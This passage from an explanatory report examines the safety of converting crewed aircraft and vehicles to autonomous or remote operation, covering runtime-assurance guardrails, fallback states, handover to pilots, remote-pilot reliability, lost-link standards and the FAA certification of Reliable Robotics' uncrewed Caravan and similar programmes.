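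Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe tests of a related method on a modified F-16. The system, called Guardrails, blends commands gradually and does not switch abruptly. It uses a model of the jet to predict what would happen if the jet began a backup manoeuvre now. The smallest safety margin in that prediction, h, determines how much control the backup gets:

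command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

The designers choose β, which sets how sharply the backup takes over. If β is 1, λ is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.37 at a margin of 1, and 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot took the place of the complex function and tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the jet within its altitude limits and out of a forbidden area. The measured load on the jet exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the actuators' response was more complicated than the one modeled. The jet also bobbed near the altitude limits as the balance of control shifted between the pilot and the guardrails.

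These results are encouraging, but they come from a research jet that already accepted computer commands and whose handling was well known to engineers. An old aeroplane with stretched cables and a slipping clutch may differ more from its model, and would then need wider margins. Singletary also heads a company that develops safety technology for autonomous systems.

Engineers also need evidence that the monitor's own code is correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), the team proved that the generated code matched its specification and tested how much time and memory it used. Such a proof cannot show that the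 engineers specified the right limits.

### Stopping, anchoring and landing

A recovery function can deal with the immediate danger, but the machine may then need a fallback state in which to wait for help. That state determines which of the machine's original components must still work after the failure.

Mohan quotes a definition of a road vehicle's minimal risk condition as one that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not complete its trip. A truck can usually stop, and many heavy trucks can do so without electricity because springs apply their parking brakes when air pressure is lost. But a truck that only brakes may come to rest in a traffic lane or on a railway crossing. To reach the shoulder, it also needs steering, some knowledge of its surroundings and enough power for both.

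A ship can hold position or anchor, and each depends on different equipment. Holding position in wind and current requires propulsion and a reliable position signal, so it is impossible after a total loss of power. Anchoring requires shallow enough water, a seabed that holds the anchor and room for the ship to swing. If the crew used to release the anchor by hand, its brake and release gear become critical parts that whoever converts the ship has to automate.

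A disabled ship in the open sea may be able to drift for a while. If it starts six nautical miles from shore and drifts towards land at two knots, it reaches shore in three hours. With no engineers aboard to restart the engine, that time helps only if the ship can repair or reconfigure itself, or if a tug or repair team can reach it.

An aeroplane has to keep flying until it lands, whereas a quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone, can stop in the air. Singletary and colleagues used a stop as the quadrotor's backup manoeuvre, and it stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual boundary. The backup for the F-16 was a level 180-degree turn, which leaves the jet using fuel and still needing somewhere to land.

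If a small aeroplane's generator stops with its engine, the existing battery has to power the flight controls, sensors and computers throughout the glide, and the wheel brakes after touchdown. Suppose the engine stops 1,500 metres above the ground and the aeroplane glides ten metres forward for every metre it descends. In still air, it can reach a landing place up to 15 kilometres away. At 36 metres per second, a glide of that distance lasts about seven minutes.

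A monitor that checks only for immediate dangers could approve a manoeuvre that puts the last suitable runway out of reach. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies a similar gap in road vehicles, where most methods check for collisions and other local dangers but not whether a command leaves enough resources to complete the mission. An aircraft's monitor would have to check the remaining fuel or height.

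Some faults do not require an immediate landing. *Evaluation of certification case studies* (Roelen, Wever and colleagues, 2015) describes a proposed system for remotely piloted aircraft that would detect failures, reconfigure the aircraft and try to keep it on its planned path. By contrast, a German cargo-drone study described by Nagarajan and colleagues used runtime assurance to end the flight if the aircraft left its permitted area, before it could fly over people. Ending the flight may be acceptable for a small aircraft over empty land, but not for one with passengers.

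### Giving control back to a person

An optionally crewed machine must also let a person aboard take control. Even if that person reacts in time, the equipment may fail to release the controls or may release them in a dangerous position.

For large aeroplanes, eCFR's *Flight guidance system* requires quick-disengagement controls for each pilot. Pressing one should free the flight controls, but a seized motor or stuck clutch can still resist the pilot. A fault report in Flying's *Control System Servos* describes a crew who switched off their autopilot at about 40,000 feet after the aircraft's nose began to rise and fall. The aircraft then would not trim properly, and late in the flight the yoke was very hard to move in pitch. Mechanics reproduced the problem on the ground and replaced the elevator servo, but the report does not explain what had failed inside it.

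Electrical faults can have the same effect. A relay can weld shut, or the button may only send a request to the software that is already malfunctioning. A safer design has the button cut the clutch's power directly. However, a brief power interruption in that circuit would also release the controls, and when no pilot is aboard, nobody can take them. An optionally piloted aircraft therefore needs protection against both failure to disengage when a pilot is aboard and accidental disengagement when no one is. If a switch selects between the two modes, that switch is safety-critical too.

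Many systems also let a person override the automation by pushing against it. If the force required is too low, a knock or a loose bag against a pedal may trigger an override. If it is too high, the person may be unable to take control.

Handover can also fail because the person's controls do not match what the machine is doing. For example, the software may have set an engine to 60% power while the cockpit lever is still at idle. If the lever takes effect at handover, the engine drops to idle. The designer can have a motor move the lever to match the engine, or delay the transfer until the two agree. An older rule for large aeroplanes, reproduced in FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (2022), required the system to indicate how the actuator was aligned with the control system unless the two synchronised automatically. A later version, reproduced by FAA (2022), limits the disturbance that disengaging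 the autopilot may cause, even in rare or abnormal conditions.

Badly set trim can cause a similar jolt. If a servo has been holding the nose up against it, the nose may drop when the servo disengages. Cook and colleagues say the trim requirement for small aircraft may need additional criteria for control transitions and disengagement on optionally piloted designs.

An old autopilot reused in a conversion may lack modern protections. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reports that the FAA added requirements for override, speed protection and cockpit alerts, but only for future designs of large aeroplanes and business jets. Tests of an older system should therefore include handovers with the servo jammed, the power interrupted and the trim set wrongly, both with and without a pilot in the seat.

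## How much safety does a supervising or remote human restore?

Most conversions keep a qualified person in the old seat or at a remote station, and their owners rely on that person to catch what the automation misses. EASA's 2015 conditions let analysts assume that a remote crew always performs a reasonable task correctly. But in practice, the person helps only if several things go right in sequence.

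### From fault to correction

When a fault develops on a converted aircraft whose pilot is on the ground, a sensor has to detect it and the data link has to carry the signal to the pilot's display. The pilot then has to notice the signal, understand what has gone wrong and send the right command in time. On the crewed aircraft, some of these steps had alternatives. A pilot who missed a warning light might still smell smoke, and one whose switch did nothing could pull a circuit breaker.

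The following figures are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The link works | 0.999 |
| The station displays the fault | 0.99 |
| The pilot notices it | 0.95 |
| The pilot understands it | 0.90 |
| The pilot corrects it in time | 0.95 |

0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80

No single step looks bad, but a fifth of the faults get through. In the earlier example of a fault that occurred once in 100,000 hours, onboard crews caught 99 of every 100 occurrences, which left an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. With a remote pilot who catches 80, the rate is:

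10⁻⁵ × (1 − 0.80) = 2 × 10⁻⁶

That is 20 times the old rate. Matching the old crew would require each of the five steps to succeed about 99.8% of the time, unless the automation handled some of the faults before they reached the pilot.

### Time available and time needed

The last step succeeds only if:

link delay to the station + reaction time + link delay back + machine's response time < time available

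In the earlier example of a failed servo that rolls an aircraft at 15 degrees per second, a pilot on board who stops the roll after two seconds limits the bank angle to 30 degrees. If the link takes an assumed half-second each way, an equally quick remote pilot limits it to:

15 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.5) = 45 degrees

If a remote pilot is looking at another screen and takes five seconds to respond, the aircraft will be on its side, at 90 degrees of bank, by the time the pilot stops the roll.

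In slower emergencies, the link delay hardly matters compared with the time the pilot takes to decide. If an overheating battery will shut down in four minutes and the flight to the landing site takes three and a half, the pilot has 30 seconds to decide. A one-second link delay barely shortens that, but if the pilot waits a minute to see whether the temperature falls, the aircraft can no longer reach the site before the battery shuts down.

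### Why automation erodes the skills it relies on

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. But operators kept their skills by doing the routine work that designers have automated.

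An expert operator who has only watched for months loses the fine timing of manual control and may overcorrect, making the process swing back and forth. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. They need time to form a picture of what the process is doing, and those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. A supervisor who takes over suddenly has no such picture, and is probably taking over because something unusual has happened that demands more skill than normal.

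Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can alert the supervisor to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, as when an autopilot holds the nose up against badly set trim.

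Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to include general strategies as well as set responses. Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary for failures that unfold within seconds, whatever the expense.

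Bainbridge's 1983 paper gives no rate at which skills fade, and alarms and simulators are far better now. But it reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. This concern applies especially to conversions, because the first people to supervise converted aircraft or haul trucks will often have flown or driven the crewed version. A good record in the early years may therefore be partly due to skills that people no longer learn by working with the converted fleet. Optionally piloted aircraft have an advantage because their supervisors can still practise in the real cockpit.

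### The European study of reduced crews

Manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which is called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed for EASA whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

The researchers listed the situations that a two-pilot crew has to manage, such as a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and worked out how each would change with one pilot alone. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In the single-pilot arrangement they tested, the second pilot was away for 150 minutes.

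They found difficulties in five areas.

- **Incapacitation:** Nobody sits beside the pilot to notice an illness. In a 1971 simulation, fellow crew members took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no instrument that could detect all its forms, and a flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would usually notice later than a second pilot.
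- **Fatigue:** In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Waking up:** Grogginess can impair a person for up to 35 minutes after sleep. Pilots thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay out of an emergency for a fixed recovery period.
- **Cross-checking:** One pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.
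- **Physical needs:** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks, which is less than the time alone.

In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short one pilot's rest. The resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test what happens when the fire wakes the pilot.

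Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety with a lone pilot "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA limits this conclusion to current cockpit designs, and plans to focus on developing new cockpit technology and evaluating it with two pilots aboard. Their study does not show how much less safe flights with a lone pilot would be. Its experiments had few participants, and the manufacturers did not describe in detail the systems that would support the pilot. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and says automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Pilots have an interest in that answer, and the study leaves open whether better technology could make up for the missing pilot.

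A companion report, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), found that significant problems remain unsolved for airliners with one pilot from take-off to landing. It includes US figures on pilot incapacitation for 1980 to 1989. In charter and other on-demand flying, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 cases. The two kinds of flying differ in other ways, and some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses, but the comparison still supports keeping either a second pilot or a system that can finish the flight.

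### A test with people who had never flown

A US experiment appears to support the opposite conclusion. *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle* (Martos and Duerksen, 2026), a contractor study that the US transportation department published for the FAA, compared three licensed pilots with three people who had no flight experience. All six used a simulated ground station to fly an electric aircraft that takes off vertically and cruises on a wing, and all faced the same flight profile and failures.

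The pilots had between 315 and 7,600 flight hours and used displays and an autopilot like those in many modern light aircraft, with simplified controls for vertical flight. The non-pilots used a system called EZ-Fly, in which the controls set the aircraft's path directly and the automation deals with failures. On the final approach, the non-pilots' aircraft stayed closer to the intended path. When the battery cooling failed, none of the three pilots reached the landing site, while all three non-pilots' aircraft returned safely. Everyone landed safely after a different battery failure.

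However, the non-pilots did little of this flying. EZ-Fly flew their approaches without manual control and brought the aircraft back after each failure, whereas the pilots had to switch off the autopilot and land by hand. The experiment therefore compares two levels of automation much more than two groups of people. The sample was also tiny. Three successes in three attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%:

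0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

One non-pilot also abandoned the recorded approach after seeing an aircraft on the runway, so the researchers used data from that person's practice run.

The pilots' failure is more informative than the comparison for anyone retrofitting autonomy. All three noticed the yellow battery-temperature message but did not understand its urgency. They turned back only after deciding that the temperature would not improve, and took longer than the 30 seconds the researchers had allowed for a reaction. The display did not show how fast the battery was heating or when the rotors would shut down, and it turned red only when it was too late to land at the site. Two of the pilots had extensive experience in airliners, where amber means that no immediate action is needed.

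Even with advanced automation, Martos and Duerksen want a person to view the landing area and approve every landing from about 50 feet up, because sensors and databases can miss obstacles. In the EZ-Fly experiment, all three non-pilots saw the aircraft on the runway in time, but one licensed pilot noticed it only when passing over it. The experiment did not include a failure that EZ-Fly could not handle, so it does not show how an untrained person would respond to one.

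### When the link fails

*Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), from ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, sets international standards for the data link (C2 Link) between a remotely piloted aircraft and its pilot. The standards apply from November 26, 2026. They treat a link that is unavailable, too slow or unreliable as interrupted. If the link recovers within the "lost C2 Link decision time", the flight continues normally. If not, the system enters a lost-link state, and the pilot must take a deliberate action to resume normal control even after the signal returns.

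The standards don't specify how many seconds a link can be interrupted before the system declares it lost, because the acceptable time depends on the airspace. If the limit were ten seconds, an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second would travel 600 metres before the system declared the link lost.

These standards also leave open what the aircraft does next. Its designers might program it to continue along its route, circle, return or land at a chosen place, but air traffic controllers need to know beforehand which it will do. Radio failure in crewed aircraft offers a useful precedent. *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, a paper by NASA researchers and a retired safety specialist, notes that since before the Second World War, pilots who lose their radio have followed agreed routes while controllers have kept other traffic clear.

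The precedent of a crewed aircraft losing its radio covers only part of the problem, because that aircraft still has a pilot on board. When a remotely piloted aircraft loses its link, it loses every safeguard that relies on the pilot at once. The link failure may also share a cause with the fault the pilot needs to correct. For example, an electrical fault could disable both a flight sensor and the radio. Analysts therefore have to rank each failure again, assuming the link has also failed.

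### One operator and several machines

Owners have a financial reason to give each operator more than one machine. Harris (2023), in *Single-pilot airline operations*, points out that moving the second pilot to the ground saves significant money only if it takes less than one person on the ground per aircraft. Rutten and colleagues, in their single-pilot report, also see no benefit in giving each flight its own ground operator throughout. They describe an alternative in which one operator watches several flights and gives full attention to any that needs help.

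This works if the aircraft seldom need help together. Suppose, with invented figures, that one operator supervises ten aircraft, that each needs help once in 100 hours, and that each request takes ten minutes. While the operator helps one aircraft, the chance that any of the other nine calls is about:

9 × 0.01 × (10 ÷ 60) = 0.015, or 1.5%

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. McCormick and colleagues warn that engineers relying on redundant equipment have sometimes been too optimistic about independence. In one of their examples, an overflowing galley sink ruined all four of an airliner's generator control devices, which sat close together below it.

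The same reasoning applies to a shared operator. A thunderstorm, satellite-navigation jamming or a faulty software update could make all ten aircraft need help at once. If the operator deals with them one at a time, the last waits 90 minutes. All ten also lose supervision if the operator falls ill or the station loses power, whereas a pilot who falls ill in a cockpit endangers one aircraft.

Spare operators would help if they were rested and knew the current state of the flights. To justify a number of machines per operator, a converter would have to test the worst credible event that affects several machines at once, because average workload is a poor guide to what such an event would demand. An operator can supervise more machines that can wait safely, such as haul trucks stopped on level ground, than aircraft that have to keep flying.

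### The control station as part of the aircraft

The aircraft's original type certificate covers the cockpit but not a remote pilot station. ICAO defines the station as a component of the remotely piloted aircraft system, along with the aircraft and the link between them. According to Freight News (2021), ICAO's new standards cover certification of both the stations and the aircraft. Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* explains that a separate set of standards covers operators, who need their own certificate for international flights.

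In Europe, EASA's *Remote Pilot Station* (2016) set special conditions for stations used with remotely piloted aircraft undergoing type certification. The EASA panels listed for it cover human factors, electrical systems and software, among other subjects. Authorities face a similar question about remote operations centres for ships.

Treating the station as a component means that a converter's hazard analysis has to include the station's computers, power supply and software updates, because a frozen screen on the ground can be as dangerous as a frozen instrument in the cockpit. None of this equipment has a service record from the crewed aircraft. Passing control from one station to another also adds a new way to fail. ICAO allows a handover to begin only if the receiving station can confirm that its link is good enough. It also requires automatic monitoring of the link, and an alert if the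 monitor fails.

### How much of the old safety argument survives

Supporters of remote piloting can argue that a qualified person still commands the flight and applies the same training to the same hazards. Much of a modern pilot's work is already reading screens and giving commands to computers, which a person can do from the ground. Martos and Duerksen expect the roles of remote and onboard pilots to become nearly identical as automation increases.

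The opposing view is that the old safety argument relied on a person who could smell, feel and reach things that designers had not connected to a screen. McCormick and colleagues write that automation that takes over a critical decision must contribute everything to safety that a pilot did in that role, including coping with the unforeseen. A remote pilot can supply some of that judgement, but only about problems that the sensors report.

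Which view is right depends on the failure.

| Situation | What a remote pilot can do | What the aircraft needs |
|---|---|---|
| Storm across the planned route | Nearly everything an onboard pilot could | Weather data and a working link |
| Overheating battery | Choose where to land | A display of the time remaining |
| Smoke from unmonitored wiring | Nothing until a sensor reports it | Smoke detection and remote power switches |
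| Servo runaway | Very little in the first seconds | Automatic detection and cut-off |
| Lost link | Warn air traffic control by another route | The ability to finish the flight alone |

The link can fail at any time, so the last row limits how much credit an analyst can give the remote pilot in the others. Rutten and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a lone pilot on board, who might fall ill at any time. They found that the aircraft would have to be capable of almost fully autonomous flight, and that the pilot would then add value by deciding how to handle unforeseen events. A remote pilot can do the same for a converted aircraft when there is time to think, but the aircraft still needs automation that can land it without help.

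## How are converted aircraft being certified?

The Caravan that Reliable Robotics is converting has landed with nobody on board, but the company does not yet have a civil certificate for the system that landed it. The first certificate it is seeking would keep a pilot in the cockpit.

### The Caravan programme

Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna 172 with nobody aboard in 2019, then turned to the larger Caravan. It is applying for a supplemental type certificate, so Textron's original approval of the Caravan stays in force and the FAA examines the change.

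In August 2022, Reliable Robotics announced that the FAA had agreed to its certification basis, recorded in a G-1 issue paper. Reim reports in *FAA OKs Reliable Robotics’ Certification Basis For Autoflight* that the autoflight system would stay engaged from taxi through take-off, cruise and landing until the aircraft had braked to a stop. One pilot would remain on board for "abnormal procedures".

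The applicant and the FAA then had to agree on the means of compliance, in further documents called G-2 issue papers. Goldstein describes four stages in *Reliable Robotics Makes Progress On FAA Means Of Compliance*: the applicant supplies background, the FAA adds the requirements it thinks the proposal needs, the two negotiate, and they close the paper when they agree.

Automatic landing is one example of what Reliable Robotics and the FAA had to negotiate. Some airliners already land themselves, but they rely on expensive equipment at the airport. Reliable's system does not use that equipment, so the aircraft has to work out its position precisely enough to land using its own sensors and satellite navigation. Errors in those therefore become far more serious. Robert Rose, the company's chief executive, said in Revolution.Aero's *FAA accepts Reliable Robotics certification plan in full* that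 the company had adapted many of the principles behind the airliner systems for its certification plan.

The FAA accepted Reliable Robotics' certification plan in June 2023, before the last G-2 papers had closed. In February 2024 the company announced that it had agreed with the FAA on the tests and analyses that would show compliance. By December 2025 it was delivering compliance material to the FAA daily, according to Reliable Robotics (2025).

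| Step | Date | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Certification basis | August 2022 | Which rules the modified Caravan must meet |
| Certification plan | June 2023 | How the company will organise the proof |
| Means of compliance | Announced February 2024 | Which criteria, tests and analyses will count |
| Compliance evidence | Under way in December 2025 | Whether the aircraft meets them |
| Certificate with a pilot aboard | Company forecast: April to October 2028 | Routine use of the autopilot from taxi to landing |
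| Approval with the pilot on the ground | Company forecast: October 2029 at the earliest | Flight with nobody aboard |

The first three steps are agreements about what to prove, and the FAA has not yet certified the system for either kind of operation. *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes* (Dina, 2026) reports that Rose expects the first certificate in 18 to 24 months. Rose gave the same forecast in July 2023, in *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plans for Autonomous Flights* (AIN, 2023), so the expected date has slipped by the full 39 months between the two forecasts. The company completed real steps in that time, but its forecasts have not reliably predicted how long the rest would take.

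### Two demonstrations

On November 21, 2023, a modified Caravan taxied, took off, flew a circuit and landed at Hollister, California, with nobody on board. The operation took about 12 minutes, Aviation Week reports. A remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away, observers watched from the ground, and four FAA safety inspectors attended, according to the company. The avionics were closer to the version the company hoped to certify than those on its earlier flights.

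The flight is good evidence that the parts work together, but it provides almost none about rare failures, which are unlikely to occur in only 12 minutes. The inspectors' presence did not constitute approval.

The Albuquerque flights of October 2026 took place at a busier airport, with both airline and military traffic. They are part of the eIPP, a three-year federal programme with eight projects. Reliable may use the programme to carry cargo before certification. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) names Santa Fe and Durango, Colorado, as planned destinations.

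Ryan also notes that the FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was aboard the first demonstration, in mid-October. Nexithon Technologies dates the flight with a safety pilot to October 21, so it may be describing a later flight. If a pilot was aboard, the flights' value as evidence depends on how often that pilot had to intervene, which neither the company nor the FAA has announced.

### Why certify with a pilot aboard first?

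The first certificate is much easier to get if a pilot stays on board. The hazard analysis can assume that the pilot will take over after some failures, and the pilot can watch for other aircraft and handle unexpected instructions from controllers. A company can therefore get its autopilot and navigation certified before it has proved a data link or ground station.

Reliable is separately developing a radar to replace the pilot's lookout. Nexithon Technologies reports that established suppliers declined the work, so Reliable built the radar itself. The company plans to combine it with ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the FAA, and Rose expects certification by the end of 2027.

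The order also gives the company time to adapt an airline's procedures, which need their own approval, to the new autopilot. Reliable set up its own cargo airline partly to start this work, and by 2023 the airline was flying five Cessnas for FedEx.

A certificate for an autopilot with a pilot aboard would not cover the same autopilot without one. Analysts would have to reassess every failure they had ranked as less severe because the pilot could step in. The amount of work depends on how far the company designed the system from the start to fly without a pilot aboard.

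The design suggests that it did so to some extent. AIN reports that three flight computers control two sets of actuators on each primary control surface. If one computer disagrees with the other two, they can overrule it. With only two computers, a disagreement would reveal a fault but not which computer had it. The second actuator can keep a surface moving if the first loses power, though it may not help if the first jams. An autopilot that a pilot can switch off would not normally need so much duplication.

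If the company shows in the first certification that these systems meet the targets for flight without a pilot, the second will need less new evidence. If it relies on the pilot as part of the safety case instead, it will later have to show that the same equipment meets a stricter standard.

Leaving out AI makes both steps easier. "We don't use AI on the airplane", Rose told the business-aviation association NBAA, explaining that its algorithms are designed to meet existing regulations. Engineers can trace conventional flight software from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, but they cannot do this in the same way for a neural network because its behaviour comes from training. The Caravan programme may therefore become a precedent for automating an old aircraft, but it will provide little guidance on certifying a machine-learning pilot.

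### Are special conditions needed?

Reliable Robotics announced in 2023 that its accepted plan used existing regulations and required no special conditions or exemptions. The company repeated this after the Hollister flight.

The FAA has issued special conditions, its extra requirements for novel features, for retrofits that are much less ambitious than Reliable's and keep the pilot. One set covers Textron's B200-series aeroplanes, better known as King Airs, after another company added an autothrust system, which adjusts engine power automatically. Another, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017), covers an autopilot that Helitrak added to the Robinson R22, a two-seat helicopter.

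These documents show that added automation can require special conditions, but they do not show whether the Caravan needs them. The evidence on that question is the company's own account of its agreement with the FAA.

The account is plausible because, as Goldstein reports, the project uses the outcome-based Part 23 rules, as rewritten in 2017. A rule that requires every system to perform its intended function safely is more likely to cover a novel feature than one that describes particular equipment. The King Air's original certification predates the rewrite, and the rules for helicopters such as the R22 remain more prescriptive.

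That does not make the new feature any easier to prove safe. The detailed requirements that might have appeared in special conditions can go into issue papers instead, and Reliable needed such papers for its navigation and its automatic taxi, take-off and landing. The FAA publishes special conditions, and it invited public comments on those for the R22. But it does not normally publish the issue papers for a single project, so outside engineers have little chance to challenge what the agency and the company have agreed.

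The company's statement is also about a plan that keeps a pilot aboard. Cook and colleagues favour using existing rules for uncrewed aircraft but accept that special conditions may sometimes be warranted. The later approval for remote operation could be one such case.

### Military approval

After the Hollister flight, the US military approved the remotely piloted Caravan for flight tests and operational missions with the Air Force, according to Daleo's *Reliable Robotics Earns Military Airworthiness for Remotely Piloted Caravan*. The aircraft therefore has military approval for remote operation, while its civil certification, even with a pilot aboard, is still years away.

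The main difference between the two processes is who accepts the remaining risk. The FAA neither buys nor operates the Caravan. For each rule in the certification basis, it must find that the design complies or that another feature provides equivalent safety, or else grant an exemption. Once it issues a supplemental type certificate, owners of the aircraft models listed on it can have the system installed, with the certificate holder's permission, and fly under the ordinary operating rules.

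The Air Force is the customer, the operator and the approving authority. Its engineers tailor the airworthiness criteria in a defence handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, to the aircraft and its mission. If the aircraft does not meet a criterion, they assess the risk, and an official with enough authority may accept it. The approval can then limit the aircraft to a particular configuration, area or period.

Suppose a remotely piloted Caravan has a small chance of losing control on each flight. The Air Force might accept that risk for supply flights over open sea if the alternative is sending a crew into danger. A civil authority considering daily parcel flights over a city must also consider the people below, who never agreed to the risk and gain little from the flight. The same aircraft could reasonably be approved for one use and not the other, even if both authorities assessed the engineering correctly.

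Military approval does not count as a civil certificate. Military flights can still produce useful evidence if the military and civil aircraft have the same configuration and the company records its tests in a way the FAA accepts. The flights also bring in money before civil certification. Nexithon Technologies reports a $17.4 million defence contract in August 2025 to install and test the system on a Caravan. That December, the company told Congress it was due to deploy one in the Indo-Pacific in 2026.

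### Autoland and the pilot who cannot fly

On May 15, 2020, the FAA approved the Piper M600/SLS, a small aircraft, with Garmin's emergency Autoland, which can land it without help from a pilot. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes this as the first such approval. The Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet followed that year. More recently, EASA and the FAA approved the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop, with the system, according to AirPro News' *EASA and FAA Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO* (2026).

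Autoland is for emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways it can start. Somebody on board can switch it on. It can also detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and take over if the pilot does not respond, or take over if the pilot does not respond after an automatic emergency descent. It then announces its intentions by radio so that other pilots can keep clear.

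The emergency-only purpose makes a large difference to the safety case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot becomes unable to fly once in a million flight hours and that the system fails in one landing out of a thousand. The two happen together at a rate of:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

If an aircraft used the same system for every landing, with one landing per flight hour and no pilot to correct it, landings would fail at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, a million times the original rate.

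When the pilot is unconscious and no one else can fly, the likely alternative to Autoland is a crash, so even an imperfect landing system saves lives. On a routine cargo flight, the alternative is a healthy pilot, so Autoland's approval does not show that a system is reliable enough to replace the pilot. Autoland is still a useful precedent for engineering an automatic landing, including the choice of a runway and the radio calls. Its designers also have to prevent it from taking control from a pilot who is well, so it checks for a response.

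### Other conversions

Joby Aviation, which took over the autonomy business of Reliable's former rival Xwing in 2024, has its own converted Caravan. In September 2026 it flew 3,199 miles across the United States without control inputs from the safety pilot on board, according to Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*. At an assumed average of 180 miles per hour, that is about 18 hours of flying. With the earlier rule for a record with no events, the journey can support only this limit on how often a pilot would have to intervene:

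3 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.17 per hour

That result would be consistent with an intervention every six hours. The demonstration does not certify the aircraft to fly without the safety pilot.

Merlin, a Boston company developing an automated pilot, is working with Textron, which makes the Caravan and the larger SkyCourier. An outside converter may lack this cooperation from the company that holds the original design data. The two companies unveiled a version of the SkyCourier for Air Force supply missions, which *Cessna SkyCourier UX Uncrewed Cargo Concept Unveiled* (AirPro News, 2026) describes as an autonomous cargo concept. The ordinary SkyCourier's certificate does not cover flight without a crew.

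Rotor Technologies has converted the Robinson R44, a four-seat helicopter, for uncrewed work such as crop spraying. The R44's type certificate requires at least one pilot, so it cannot cover this use by itself, but US law lets the transport secretary allow certain uncrewed aircraft to fly without an ordinary airworthiness certificate after considering the risk. Such permission suits spraying empty fields from low height better than flying freight between cities, because the spraying operator can keep people away from the area below.

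Sikorsky's optionally piloted Black Hawk comes from military research. In February 2022, Sikorsky and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew the helicopter with nobody aboard at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. Clearance for a test flight is much narrower than approval for service, because the organisers can choose the weather, clear the area and stop the test. The demonstration also did not provide a civil type certificate.

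### Can the existing rules do the job?

Certifying uncrewed conversions could take years longer if the FAA had to write new regulations first. Cook and colleagues argue in a white paper for ASTM's committee AC377 that the FAA can apply its existing Part 23 rules "without rulemaking" to a wide variety of uncrewed aircraft. The approach is to identify the safety intent of each rule, meaning the harm it was written to prevent, and then find a suitable way to prevent that harm without a pilot aboard.

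The landing rule, for example, may refer to what a pilot can do, but its intent is that the aircraft stops within the published distance. The maker of an uncrewed aircraft can meet the same rule by a different means of compliance, using analysis and repeated automatic landings across the permitted range of weights and weather.

Three broader rules cover the functions the automation takes over. Rule 23.2500 requires systems to perform their intended functions throughout the permitted operating conditions, 23.2505 deals with how they work once installed, and 23.2510 deals with failures. In the landing example, the maker would have to show that the system can judge the approach, that it still can when installed in this aircraft, and that the aircraft remains acceptably safe if part of the system fails.

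Cook and colleagues also interviewed people who wrote the 2017 version of Part 23. The interviewees said the rule on the crew's controls and displays, 23.2600, was written to allow for remote pilots. This supports the argument only modestly, because the published explanation of the rule does not mention this intention. Regulators and courts would normally give more weight to the published text than to what its writers remember intending.

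Keeping the Part 23 requirements for converted aircraft saves time and also forces each applicant to explain how its aircraft deals with every hazard those requirements cover. Regulators wrote many of them in response to accidents, and a new set of rules written from scratch for uncrewed aircraft might omit lessons from some of those accidents.

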